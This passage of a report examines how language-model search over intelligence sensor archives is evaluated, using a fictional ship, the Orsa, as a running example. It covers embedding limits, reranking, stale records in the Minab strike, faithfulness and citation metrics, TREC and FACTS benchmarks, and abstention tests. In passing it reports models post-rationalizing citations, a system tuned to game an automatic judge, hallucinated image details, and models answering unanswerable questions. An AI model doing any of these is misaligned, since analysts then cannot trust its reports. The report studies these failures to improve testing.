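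The bound assumes that every possible set must be retrievable, but real users will ask for only a tiny fraction of them. The proof also doesn't identify which questions will fail. To see whether the problem shows up in practice, the team built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short texts about what invented people like and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has two correct texts, drawn from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that group.

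The single-vector models, which produce one embedding per text, struggled to find even 20% of the correct texts in their first 100 results, although the task looks trivial. BM25, a keyword search method, was close to perfect. But when the researchers replaced words in a small version of the dataset with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Similarly, a keyword search for "Orsa" would find a report that uses the name but miss one that says only "the vessel we discussed on Tuesday".

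It is less clear that embedding length caused the failure, although longer embeddings did score higher. When the team set the numbers in the embeddings directly, without a model, 12 entries were enough for the version with only the 46 texts, yet real models with far more entries still failed on it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that also found geometry was not the main difficulty in LIMIT. They attribute the failures to general problems with learning, or to relevant texts "drowning" among irrelevant ones. The paper adds that models often do far worse than the geometry allows on realistic test sets as well. Longer embeddings alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

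Some newer retrievers keep many embeddings per record, for instance one for each piece of text or patch of an image. For each part of the question, the software finds the closest part of the record and scores the match, then adds up the scores. This method, called late interaction, could match "Orsa" to the name on a hull and "berth 4" to the sign on the quay. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for it.

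Late interaction has produced moderate gains in tests. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) compared it with single embeddings on searches of visual documents, using the same training data for both. On a ranking score that rewards relevant results near the top, late interaction raised a smaller model from 54.1 to 60.5 and a larger one from 56.9 to 62.2. On LIMIT, a late-interaction model did much better than the single-vector models but was still far from solving the task. *NeoMME* (2026) notes that the mathematical results don't prove an advantage on every task, and that storage grows with the length of each record. That could be expensive for an archive with years of drone video.

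The conditions in the harbour question are exact, so it makes more sense to filter the database by ship, place and date and use similarity search only for what the filters can't express. This works only if the metadata are right, and Friday's prose report would still need a text search.

### Reranking

Another remedy is reranking, in which a slower but more capable model reads the question together with the top search results and puts them in a better order. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, the 46 texts and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly.

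In the NASA test, Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reorder the top 10 results for each of 200 questions. The mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.302 to 0.383. This measure is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, averaged over all questions. Recall in the first 10 results stayed at 48.3% because the model only changed their order. In a larger test with 600 questions, four of five language models improved the ranking significantly.

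Reranking could move Tuesday's clouded image below the images that show the *Orsa*, but it can't add Thursday's video if the search never found it. Fetching 100 records before reranking helps, because recall was almost twice as high in the first 100 as in the first 10. However, the team warns that models pay less attention to individual items when the prompt is very long.

### "Nothing was seen" and "nothing was looking"

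Tuesday's clouded image lowered precision in the first example because it doesn't show the ship. But an analyst needs that image to know that the question is still open for Tuesday. Standard relevance scores don't account for records that are useful because they reveal a gap in the observations.

A search that returns no sighting can mean that a sensor observed the berth and the ship wasn't there, or that no sensor observed the berth. A coverage map separates the two. For every place and time in the question, it lists which sensors were looking and whether they could see. For the user with a Top Secret clearance, the map of berth 4 would look like this:

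| Day | Observation of berth 4 | What the archive supports |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Clear satellite image | Ship present |
| Tuesday | Satellite image, cloud | Unknown |
| Wednesday | Clear satellite image, radar image | Ship present |
| Thursday | Drone video | Ship present |
| Friday | No image, but a report on an intercepted signal | Ship present, according to the report |
| Saturday | None | Unknown |
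| Sunday | None | Unknown |

The archive holds satellite and radar images from Saturday and Sunday, but they show the fuel pier and the dry dock. A system that checked only whether the harbour had any imagery on those days would wrongly treat the berth as covered. Even a sighting records only one moment, so Monday morning's image doesn't show whether the *Orsa* was still there in the evening. In ship-tracking data, a missing signal can also mean that the crew switched the transmitter off.

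Software can build such a map from metadata that archives usually hold already. *OSGR* uses such metadata to score how well a set of items fits the place and period in the question. The accuracy gain described earlier is for the whole method, not this check alone. In *GeoFaham*, the agent that searches image catalogues checks whether the images cover the area before any analysis starts. If they don't, it can widen the time window, switch to another collection or report a failure.

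Reporting a failure is the safest of these options. If the agent widens the time window without telling the user, it might answer a question about Tuesday with a genuine image that clearly shows the ship but was taken on Wednesday.

### Records that are true but out of date

A record can be accurate when written but out of date by the time someone relies on it. The best-documented case is the strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images from 2013 show the school and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base as one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. The outlet gives death tolls ranging from 156 (Amnesty International) to at least 182 (Iranian state media).

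An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but didn't update that database.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting software had alerts for targets whose information was old and needed checking. CNN's sources said that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Analysts had prioritized updating mobile and higher-threat targets over fixed sites such as the school.

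Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence, old satellite imagery and overreliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed. Staff at the US command for the Middle East apparently expected Maven to spot stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

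These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the Pentagon had not yet published the results of its investigation. None of the accounts describes anyone asking a language model about the site, so the case is evidence about stale records rather than plain-language search.

The case still matters for this kind of search because precision and recall would not have revealed the problem. A search of the targeting database for this compound would have returned a record about the right place. Missing the analyst's note would not have lowered recall, because the note was in another system. Better embeddings or reranking would have made no difference.

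Date limits are the obvious remedy, but it matters which date they use. A record can carry the date of the observation, the date someone entered it and the date someone last reviewed it. Later reviews of the Minab building left its outdated entry in place, so a filter on the review date could have let that entry through. The date of the newest image or report supporting the claim is a better guide. The right age limit also depends on the subject. A ship's position can be out of date within an hour, whereas a building usually keeps the same use for years, which is presumably why fixed sites were a low priority for updates.

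Commanders reportedly overrode warnings, so showing a record's age may not be enough when people are in a hurry. A stricter system would not treat an old record as current until someone had checked it against newer data. According to Zee News, Palantir has since developed tools that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag anything that could rule out a target. There appear to be no public figures on how many stale records these tools catch.

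## How is an answer checked against the records it cites?

Even when a search finds the right records, the language model can misreport them, so an answer needs to be checked separately for faithfulness, correctness and completeness. Faithfulness is the degree to which the fetched records support the answer's claims. Correctness is whether those claims agree with the facts, regardless of what is in the records. Completeness is how much of the archive's relevant information the answer reports, counting only what the user is allowed to see.

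An answer can have some of these qualities without the others. If a detection program misidentified the ship in Monday's image, the claim that the *Orsa* was at berth 4 on Monday would be faithful to the archive but incorrect. If the answer says the ship was away on Tuesday and it had in fact sailed, the claim is correct only by luck, because Tuesday's image shows only cloud. An answer that mentions only Monday is faithful and correct, but it is incomplete for a user with a Top Secret clearance because it leaves out three days.

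Faithfulness is the easiest of the three to automate because a program can check it with only the answer and the fetched records. Checking correctness requires an outside source of truth, which often doesn't exist for a foreign harbour. Checking completeness requires someone who has gone through the archive.

### Testing an answer claim by claim

Suppose the user with a Top Secret clearance gets this answer: "The *Orsa* was at berth 4 on Monday morning, on Wednesday morning and again on Wednesday night. On Tuesday she was absent." The usual check starts by splitting the answer into claims that each make sense on their own. A second program then compares each claim with the fetched records. This program can be an entailment model (a neural network trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) or a language-model judge (a general model with written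 instructions for giving a verdict).

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The *Orsa* was at berth 4 on Monday morning | Record 1, clear satellite image | Supported |
| The *Orsa* was at berth 4 on Wednesday morning | Record 4, clear satellite image | Supported |
| The *Orsa* was at berth 4 on Wednesday night | Record 5, radar image | Supported |
| The *Orsa* was absent from berth 4 on Tuesday | Record 3, cloud over the berth | Not supported |

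The program then divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{3}{4}$$

The score depends on how the program splits the answer into claims. If it merges the two Wednesday sightings into one claim, the same answer scores 2/3. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if the same program split both sets of answers.

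Splitting an answer into claims is also hard, because a phrase like "again on Wednesday night" names neither the ship nor the berth. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that attaches a citation to the single word "tallest". A checker has to use the rest of the answer to reconstruct the actual claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

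The checker can also repeat the model's mistake. The description of Tuesday's image doesn't mention the *Orsa*, and the checker might treat this omission as confirmation that the ship was absent. These checks also compare only text with text, so checking an answer about an image depends on the description being correct.

A faithfulness score also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. The archive has records of the *Orsa* at the berth on four days, and the answer names two of them, so its completeness is 2/4. Deleting the sentence about Tuesday would raise faithfulness to 1 but leave completeness at 2/4. Because the right answer depends on the user's clearance, a tester has to work out the expected answer separately for each level of access.

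### Citation precision and citation recall

Many systems attach citations to their sentences so users can look up the evidence. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they belong to, and citation recall is the share of sentences whose citations support them. These measures describe the finished answer, unlike the precision and recall of a search.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation programme backed by NIST, gives partial credit when it scores citations. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A citation earns 1 point if the document supports the whole sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none. A sentence without a citation also earns 0.

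Suppose an answer about the *Orsa* has three sentences. One says that she was at berth 4 on Monday and Wednesday but cites only Monday's image, which earns 0.5. Another says that she was there on Wednesday night and cites the radar image, which earns 1. The last says that she was absent on Tuesday and cites nothing. That makes 1.5 points for two citations and three sentences:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75 \qquad \text{citation recall} = \frac{0.5 + 1 + 0}{3} = 0.5$$

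If the sentence about Tuesday had cited the clouded image, precision would have been 1.5/3, or 0.5. So a system can raise its citation precision by leaving its weakest claims uncited, and only citation recall shows the problem. It can also inflate precision by citing sources for things the user already knows. Wallat and colleagues show an answer that cites three documents for a novel's title, which was already in the question, and none for the fact the user asked about.

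TREC's assessors read only the first document cited for each sentence. If the sentence about Monday and Wednesday had cited both images, an assessor who read only the first would still have given it half credit. Many questions about a sensor archive need several records to support one claim, so a checker would have to read all of them together.

### Right citation, wrong reason

A model can also make a claim from memory and then look for a record that agrees with it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. This definition is stricter than the one used above, which requires only support.

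The researchers tested Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations, on questions about Wikipedia passages. They took short cited phrases from its answers, usually two to four tokens long, pasted them into other passages where they had no context, and asked the same questions again. The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the researchers counted how often it now cited the altered passage for that phrase. It did so 12% of the time for randomly chosen passages, 57% for passages it had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

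The experiment doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the rate at which one model cited doctored passages, not the share of its ordinary citations that were post-rationalized. The model may also have used the original passage and added the doctored one as an extra citation. But the experiment does show that a matching phrase is often enough for a passage to be cited, even when the rest of the passage offers no evidence.

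It is debatable how much it matters whether a model answered from memory if the cited record supports the claim. An analyst who opens Monday's image and sees the *Orsa* has good evidence either way. But a model that answers from memory may give the same answer even when the records contradict it. The analyst may also mistake one source for two. If the model repeats a press report it remembers about the ship but cites a classified record that merely mentions her, the analyst may think the record confirms the report.

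One way to test whether an answer relies on the record it cites is to change that record. A tester could replace Monday's image in a copy of the archive with one of an empty berth and repeat the question. If the answer still places the *Orsa* there on Monday and cites the new image, the model isn't relying on that image. Some systems write the answer first and search for citations afterwards, so their citations can't reflect how the model reached its answer.

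### Measuring completeness with nuggets

TREC's RAG track has measured the completeness of answers since its first edition in 2024 by scoring them against lists of "nuggets", which are short statements of things a good answer should contain. A nugget is "vital" if an answer can't be good without it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

In 2025, several language models drafted nuggets from documents relevant to each question, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, merged the drafts. Assessors from NIST then rewrote unclear nuggets, split up complicated ones and corrected their importance. Finally, an assessor or a language model decided whether each answer contained each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score, strict vital recall, counts only full matches:

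$$\text{strict vital recall} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets fully present in the answer}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

For the user with a Top Secret clearance, the vital nuggets would be the ship's presence on Monday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. The answer above contains two of them, so it scores 2/4. Its false claim about Tuesday does not lower its score, because nugget scoring only counts the vital nuggets an answer contains.

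Because nuggets come from documents, they can also miss gaps in the observations. Tuesday's image could yield the nugget that cloud hid the berth. But no record shows that the berth went unobserved at the weekend, so that fact would become a nugget only if an assessor added it from a coverage map.

The 2025 track used 105 questions, each two or three sentences long, on a large collection of web pages. Answers could be up to 400 words long. NIST's assessors scored vital nuggets on 22 questions and citations on 17. The table shows four of the systems, with a single citation score for each because each system's citation precision equaled its recall.

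| System | Citation score, human | Citation score, automatic | Vital nuggets, human | Vital nuggets, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The system with the best-supported sentences gave the least complete answers of the 20 systems that assessors scored for nuggets by hand. Its name suggests that it didn't use a language model to write them, so it may have copied sentences from documents, which would make them easy to support. The most complete system, Kun-Third, left out 61% of the vital nuggets, and its citation score was less than half that of the best-supported system. Another system's answers were both incomplete and poorly supported, scoring 0.23 on vital nuggets and 0.09 on citations.

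An answer can cover most parts of a question and still leave out important details. The track also split each question into parts and counted a part as covered if the answer fully contained at least one of its nuggets. By that standard, Kun-Third covered 70% of the parts but gave only 39% of the vital nuggets. An answer about the *Orsa* could mention satellite images, radar and intercepts and still miss half the days.

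### How well automatic judges agree with people

Having people check every answer is slow, so most developers use language models as judges. The TREC results suggest that these judges are better at ranking systems than at scoring them. Upadhyay and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

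On the 17 questions with human citation scores, an automatic judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, ranked the systems much as the assessors did but gave almost every system a higher score. The largest gaps were around 30 points, and in one case citation precision was 0.80 when scored by the judge and 0.49 when scored by people. A developer can probably use such a judge to tell which of two designs is better. But an agency that relied on the judge's scores to enforce a minimum citation precision of 0.75 would have approved that system.

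Nugget scores have the same bias. All 20 systems scored higher when GPT-4.1, rather than a human assessor, decided which nuggets an answer contained. The automatic results were closest to the human ones when people had judged the documents and edited the nuggets, and furthest when language models did every step.

Judging the documents is a weak point. In a separate task, 36 automatic runs graded documents for relevance on a five-point scale, and the best one gave the same grade as the human assessor only 34% of the time. Some of those matches would occur by chance, and Cohen's κ corrects for this:

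$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The best run reached 0.21.

A second set of human ratings comes from Google's FACTS benchmarks for factual accuracy. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested possible judges on 320 answers, asking whether the source document supported every claim in each answer. The published rates imply that people considered 252 of the answers fully supported and 68 not.

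The benchmark uses two of these judges. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 unsupported answers but wrongly flagged 69 supported ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly flagged 42. GPT-5 agreed with people on 72% of the answers and Gemini on 76%. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with people on 79% without catching any errors. The researchers therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers.

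The test was demanding because overlooking one claim was enough to make a verdict wrong. Judging one claim at a time may be easier. But a check that misses a third to a half of the unsupported answers can't replace an analyst who reads the records.

Developers can also tune a system to its judge. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes entries to two TREC tracks from a team that filtered out weak citations with a check similar to one track's automatic judge. On that track, the filter raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the team's methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On the other track, where people did the scoring, the team's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks used different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the automatic scores evidently no longer separated good methods from worse ones.

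Language models also tend to favour their own answers, so Cheng and colleagues use models from two companies as judges. That may be difficult on a classified network with few approved models. If the same model writes and checks the answers, it may well make the false inference from Tuesday's cloud and then miss the error when checking.

### How faithful recent models are

The grounding test in the FACTS suite measures whether a model uses only the document it is given. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens from a field such as finance, law or medicine, and an instruction to use nothing else. An answer passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The answer must also address the request, because a model could otherwise score well with vague answers that contain almost nothing to check.

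In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported scores for 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and the newer Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led the public leaderboard with 76.17%. More recent models may do better, but Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that a newer model isn't always more faithful than its predecessor.

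These scores give an answer credit only if all its claims are supported, so the answer about the *Orsa* would get none, although three of its four claims are fine. The share of unsupported claims can therefore be much smaller than a quarter. If each claim has the same chance $p$ of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ claims passes with probability $p^n$. With 20 claims and $p = 0.985$, that is about 0.74, so a score of 74% could occur with errors in only 1.5% of claims. A reader who depends on the whole answer would still find an error in about one in four answers.

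Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version had 1,719 prompts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the top early score, 83.6%. The current version uses the same prompts but different judges, so its lower top score doesn't show that models have become worse.

The test probably overstates how well a system that searches a sensor archive would perform. Its prompts were chosen to avoid requiring expert knowledge or logical reasoning, and every document was relevant. An archive returns clouded images, conflicting reports and records of the wrong ship, and the model has to sort them out before it writes an answer.

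### Declining to answer

When a question can't be settled from the records, the answer should state that. The closest figures on this come from another FACTS test, in which models answer 1,884 difficult questions using web search. A judge marks each response as right, wrong or not attempted.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
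| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 8.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 18.5% | 21.5% |

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro gave 14 more right answers per 100 questions and 3.8 more wrong ones. If declining to answer does no harm, Claude is the better choice only when a wrong answer does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer easily does that much harm when someone is choosing a target, but it may not in a first look through an archive. Declining often doesn't guarantee good judgment, since Gemini 2.5 Flash declined about as often as Claude but was wrong more than twice as often.

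However, every question in this test had a human-verified answer, so it measures how often models give up on answerable questions, not whether they notice that evidence is missing. The FACTS grounding test has the same limitation, because its documents contain what the user asks for.

Missing evidence should be more common in a classified archive than in these tests, because access rules hide records from most users. To a user without a clearance, a day whose records are hidden looks the same as a day with no records. A model that fills gaps with guesses would therefore make more mistakes for users with lower clearances, even if it did well in tests with full access.

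A single "not attempted" label is also too coarse for the harbour question, because the records are sufficient to answer it for some days but not others. A tester with a Top Secret clearance could check the answer for each day separately, then remove Thursday's video from a copy of the archive and repeat the question. The answer for Thursday should change from "present" to "unknown", and the answers for the other days should stay the same.

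### What intelligence rules require beyond these scores

American intelligence agencies had rules for checking analysis long before they had language models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, sets these rules. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, covers the quality of analysis, and its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, covers citations. ODNI approved the analytic standards again in June 2023, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

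Directive 206 applies to designated types of reports that an agency reviews and sends to outside readers. An answer on an analyst's screen normally isn't one of these, but an analyst who uses the answer in such a report has to meet the directive's requirements. The scores described above cover only a small part of those requirements.

| Requirement | Directive | What the automatic scores miss |
|---|---|---|
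| Cite a source wherever the analysis depends on it | 206 | Citation scores test whether a record supports a claim, not whether the claim depends on it |
| Cite the most original usable source | 206 | A summary of a summary scores as well as the original report |
| Describe the quality of sources, including their age and possible deception | 203 and 206 | Faithfulness scoring treats every fetched record as true |
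| State how likely a judgment is, and explain the uncertainty | 203 | A claim is either supported or not |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | 203 | A reasonable judgment counts as an unsupported claim |
| Assess plausible alternative explanations | 203 | An answer with one explanation can get full marks |
| Explain changes from earlier analysis | 203 | The program scores each answer on its own |

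A faithfulness score of 3/4 means that the records support three out of four claims in the answer. It doesn't give the probability that any of them is true, so it can't be translated into the likelihood terms in Directive 203. The directive gives each term a range of probabilities, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely".

The directive also tells analysts not to combine a likelihood and a level of confidence in one sentence, because confidence describes the basis for a judgment and likelihood describes the event. Software could find sentences that break this rule, but checking whether "likely" was the right word is much harder. A tester would have to collect many judgments with that label and see whether 55% to 80% of them turned out to be true. For some judgments, such as one about a foreign harbour on a cloudy day, the truth may never be known.

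The rules and the scores conflict over judgments. An analyst might write that the *Orsa* was likely at berth 4 on Tuesday, assuming she didn't leave and return between Monday and Wednesday. Directive 203 allows this if the analyst states the assumption, and it says analysts shouldn't avoid difficult judgments just to lower the risk of being wrong. An entailment model would mark the sentence as unsupported, because no record shows the ship on Tuesday. A system trained to maximise faithfulness would probably learn to leave such sentences out. A better check would separate reported facts from judgments, test the facts against the records and leave the judgments to a person.

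Directive 206 also strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most and where they confirm or contradict each other. For the *Orsa*, this statement would include the fact that a satellite image and a radar image both show her on Wednesday, while the claim about Friday depends on a single report about an intercepted signal. An average over claims gives both days the same weight.

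The directive also covers sources that change or disappear. If an analyst cites an online post or a chat transcript, for instance, the agency generally has to keep a record of it for at least a year. A live archive can change too, so the same question may return different records tomorrow. To recheck an answer later, an agency would need to save the question, the fetched records and the answer together.

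Neither directive explains how analysts should document their use of an AI tool, according to Pangea Research. A 2024 supplementary standard does, but it covers publicly and commercially available information, so it wouldn't apply to a Secret drone video of the *Orsa*.

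## How are answers drawn from images, tracks and measurements tested?

The checks described so far compare text with text, but the evidence in a sensor archive is often a picture, a time series or a table of measurements. If a vision-language model reports three trucks on the quay in Thursday's drone video when there are only two, an answer that repeats this count is wrong even though it matches the model's description.

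In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test answers about satellite images. They count a statement in the model's reasoning or answer as a hallucination if the image doesn't support it. Their test has 371 image-question pairs, and they trace many errors to two causes. Either the model doesn't find the relevant spot in a large scene, or it finds the spot but can't make out the detail. With the *Orsa*, the model might look at the wrong berth, or look at the right one and mistake a similar ship for her.

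Three language models acted as judges. The researchers compared each judge with the other two on the cases where those two agreed. GPT-5.2 gave the same verdict 93% of the time, Qwen3-max 90% and Gemini 3 Pro 79%. These figures leave out the cases where the other two judges disagreed, which are probably the hardest. All three models can also make the same mistake, which would still count as agreement.

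A model can give a correct answer based on a false description. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, by the same group (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives examples of models that invented a swing, overlooked cars entering a car park, or got a colour or position wrong. When the group ran a small model on about 20,000 training questions, only about a third of its responses had both a correct answer and no errors flagged in the reasoning. Another small model did the flagging, so the figure is rough.

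They also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38% on a set of real-world satellite-image questions, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, scored 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had led the FACTS test of faithfulness to documents. A model's score on documents is therefore weak evidence of how well it reads satellite images.

### Re-running the query

If the answer came from a formal query, a tester can write a correct query for the same question, run both and compare the results. This exposes errors such as searching the wrong week or using the wrong outline for a berth. A query that is written differently but returns the same rows still passes.

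Two queries can also return the same answer by chance, even when one is wrong. Every detection of the *Orsa* in the harbour archive is at berth 4, so a query that omits the berth still returns Monday, Wednesday and Thursday. Running both queries on a second copy of the archive, in which the ship also spends Saturday at the fuel pier, would reveal the error. But re-running them can't reveal errors in the detections table itself, because both queries read the same table.

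The comparison also requires data and tools that stay the same between runs. Krechetova and Kochedykov (2025) therefore saved local copies of the datasets for *GeoBenchX*, their test of AI agents on mapping tasks. *ThinkGeo*, a benchmark described below, uses image-analysis tools whose output can vary, so *Bridging Perception and Action* (2026) keeps only the 387 *ThinkGeo* tasks on which the tools behave consistently. This makes the test repeatable but may also remove images that are hard to interpret. The geospatial company Element 84's system records how it produced each result and from which data, so a tester could repeat the steps later.

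### Recomputing from the raw data

Counts, distances and times can be recomputed without the language model. The result rarely matches to the last decimal, so the tester has to set a tolerance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBench*, a set of tasks on weather, climate and satellite data, use the largest of three values: a fixed margin $\tau_{\text{abs}}$, a percentage $\tau_{\text{rel}}$ of the true value $y$, and a minimum $f$. An answer $\hat{y}$ then gets this score:

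$$\lambda = \max(\tau_{\text{abs}},\ \tau_{\text{rel}}|y|,\ f) \qquad n = \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{\lambda} \qquad \text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & n \le 1 \\ 2^{-(n-1)} & n > 1 \end{cases}$$

If the *Orsa* spent 10 hours at the berth and the tolerance is 30 minutes, an answer of 10 hours 15 minutes scores 1. An answer of 11 hours is off by twice the tolerance, so it scores 1/2, or 0 under a stricter version of the score.

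Recomputing an answer catches errors of method that a text check would miss. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the trend in yearly land temperature in the Ganges Delta from 2015 to 2020. One agent used only the image from 1 January of each year and found a rise of 0.58 degrees a year. Another averaged all 161 images by year and found a fall of 1.45 degrees a year. Neither trend was statistically significant. A sentence reporting the rise would still have passed a text check, because it would have matched the tool's output.

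To catch an error, the recomputation has to start before the step that introduced it. In another of their examples, a tool measured the area of small vehicles as 507 square metres because its outline included a swimming pool. Anyone who recomputed the area from that outline would get 507 again. A better outline gave 34 square metres, which was within the accepted range. Raw data have faults as well. *Privacy-Preserving Data Quality Assessment for Time-Series IoT Sensors* (2025) lists drift, bias, missing data and values stuck at zero among the common ones. If a radar's clock runs ten minutes fast, every arrival time recomputed from its data will be ten minutes late.

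### Planted records and questions without an answer

A tester can swap, remove or add records in a copy of the archive. If the tester adds an image of the *Orsa* at berth 4 on Saturday, the answer should now include Saturday and otherwise stay the same. *VB* (2026) applies this idea to photographs, using small edits to check that a model's judgment changes if and only if the evidence does.

*Dr. No* (2026) describes MM-UPD, a test set that pairs each solvable question about an image with an unsolvable version. A model gets credit only if it answers the first and declines the second, so it cannot do well by always answering or always declining.

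*GeoBenchX* shows why the pairing matters. Of its 202 tasks, 98 can't be solved with the data and tools provided. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are history, but the pattern is instructive:

| Model | Solvable tasks solved | Unsolvable tasks declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% |
| o3-mini | 21% | 76% |

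Declining every task would have been correct for 98 of 202, or 49%. Of the seven models tested, only GPT-4o scored higher overall, at about 51%. A single average would therefore make a useless system look competitive, so a tester should report the two columns separately.

More recent models still have trouble noticing that evidence is missing, at least with ordinary photographs. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three of four open models never declined to answer when researchers removed the images and left only the questions. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. An analyst who asks how many ships are in a picture that failed to load could well get a number. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), some questions were unanswerable because an object blocked the view. No model both declined more than 55% of these questions and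 was right more than 55% of the time when it declined.

Artificial records can be easy to recognise as artificial. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a test set whose makers created unanswerable questions by blanking out table cells. A simple program could identify these items more than 99% of the time from the image alone. Similarly, a system might learn to recognise a cloud that a tester pasted over berth 4 and still misread a real cloud.

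### Expert marking

An expert can look at the image, notice that a shadow makes a ship seem longer, and recognise a reasonable answer that nobody anticipated. Expert review is the only one of the four tests in which someone can check whether the evidence itself is sound, but it is slow. Nguyen and colleagues report that the 403 tasks in *TerraBench* took about 117 person-days of expert work. Reviewers kept only about half of the proposed tasks, and three quarters of those needed more than one run before the reference solution was final. Two reviewers who checked a sample agreed well but not perfectly, with a Cohen's κ of 0.69.

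Both experts and ordinary users can write the questions as well as mark the answers. For *SensorQA* (2025), a dataset on sensors that monitor daily life, Reichman, Truxal and colleagues had people write roughly 5,600 questions about long time series and paired them with answers from the data. People word questions more naturally than a program would, but questions about someone's daily routine are very different from questions about a radar track.

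Language models can do some of the marking. Krechetova and Kochedykov scored 44 solutions by hand, and their three model judges each gave the same score in 82% to 91% of cases. The judges compared the agent's steps with a reference solution and didn't look at the finished maps.

*USFGeoAI* (Gamracy, Sodhi and colleagues) describes an image-search system in which users mark each suggested match "yes" or "no". This checks how many of the suggested matches are right (precision), but not how many of the matching images in the archive the search found (recall).

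### Scores on satellite and climate tasks

Several benchmarks combine these methods to test agents that call image-analysis and measurement tools. *ThinkGeo* (Shabbir, Munir and colleagues, 2025) contains 436 tasks, such as counting the buildings within a certain distance of a flood, based on 311 satellite and aerial images. The questions don't name any of the 14 tools, so the agent must work out which to use and in what order. Experts and a program checked each task. *Earth-Agent* (2025) introduced Earth-Bench, which adds spectral data and finished data products such as temperature maps.

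In *RSure-Agent*, Liu and colleagues tested newer models on both benchmarks and on TerraLogic, a benchmark of long chains of spatial reasoning. They used their own tools and a program that checks each tool's output. The *TerraBench* scores come from a different agent and are the share of requested values that fell within tolerance.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Best other model |
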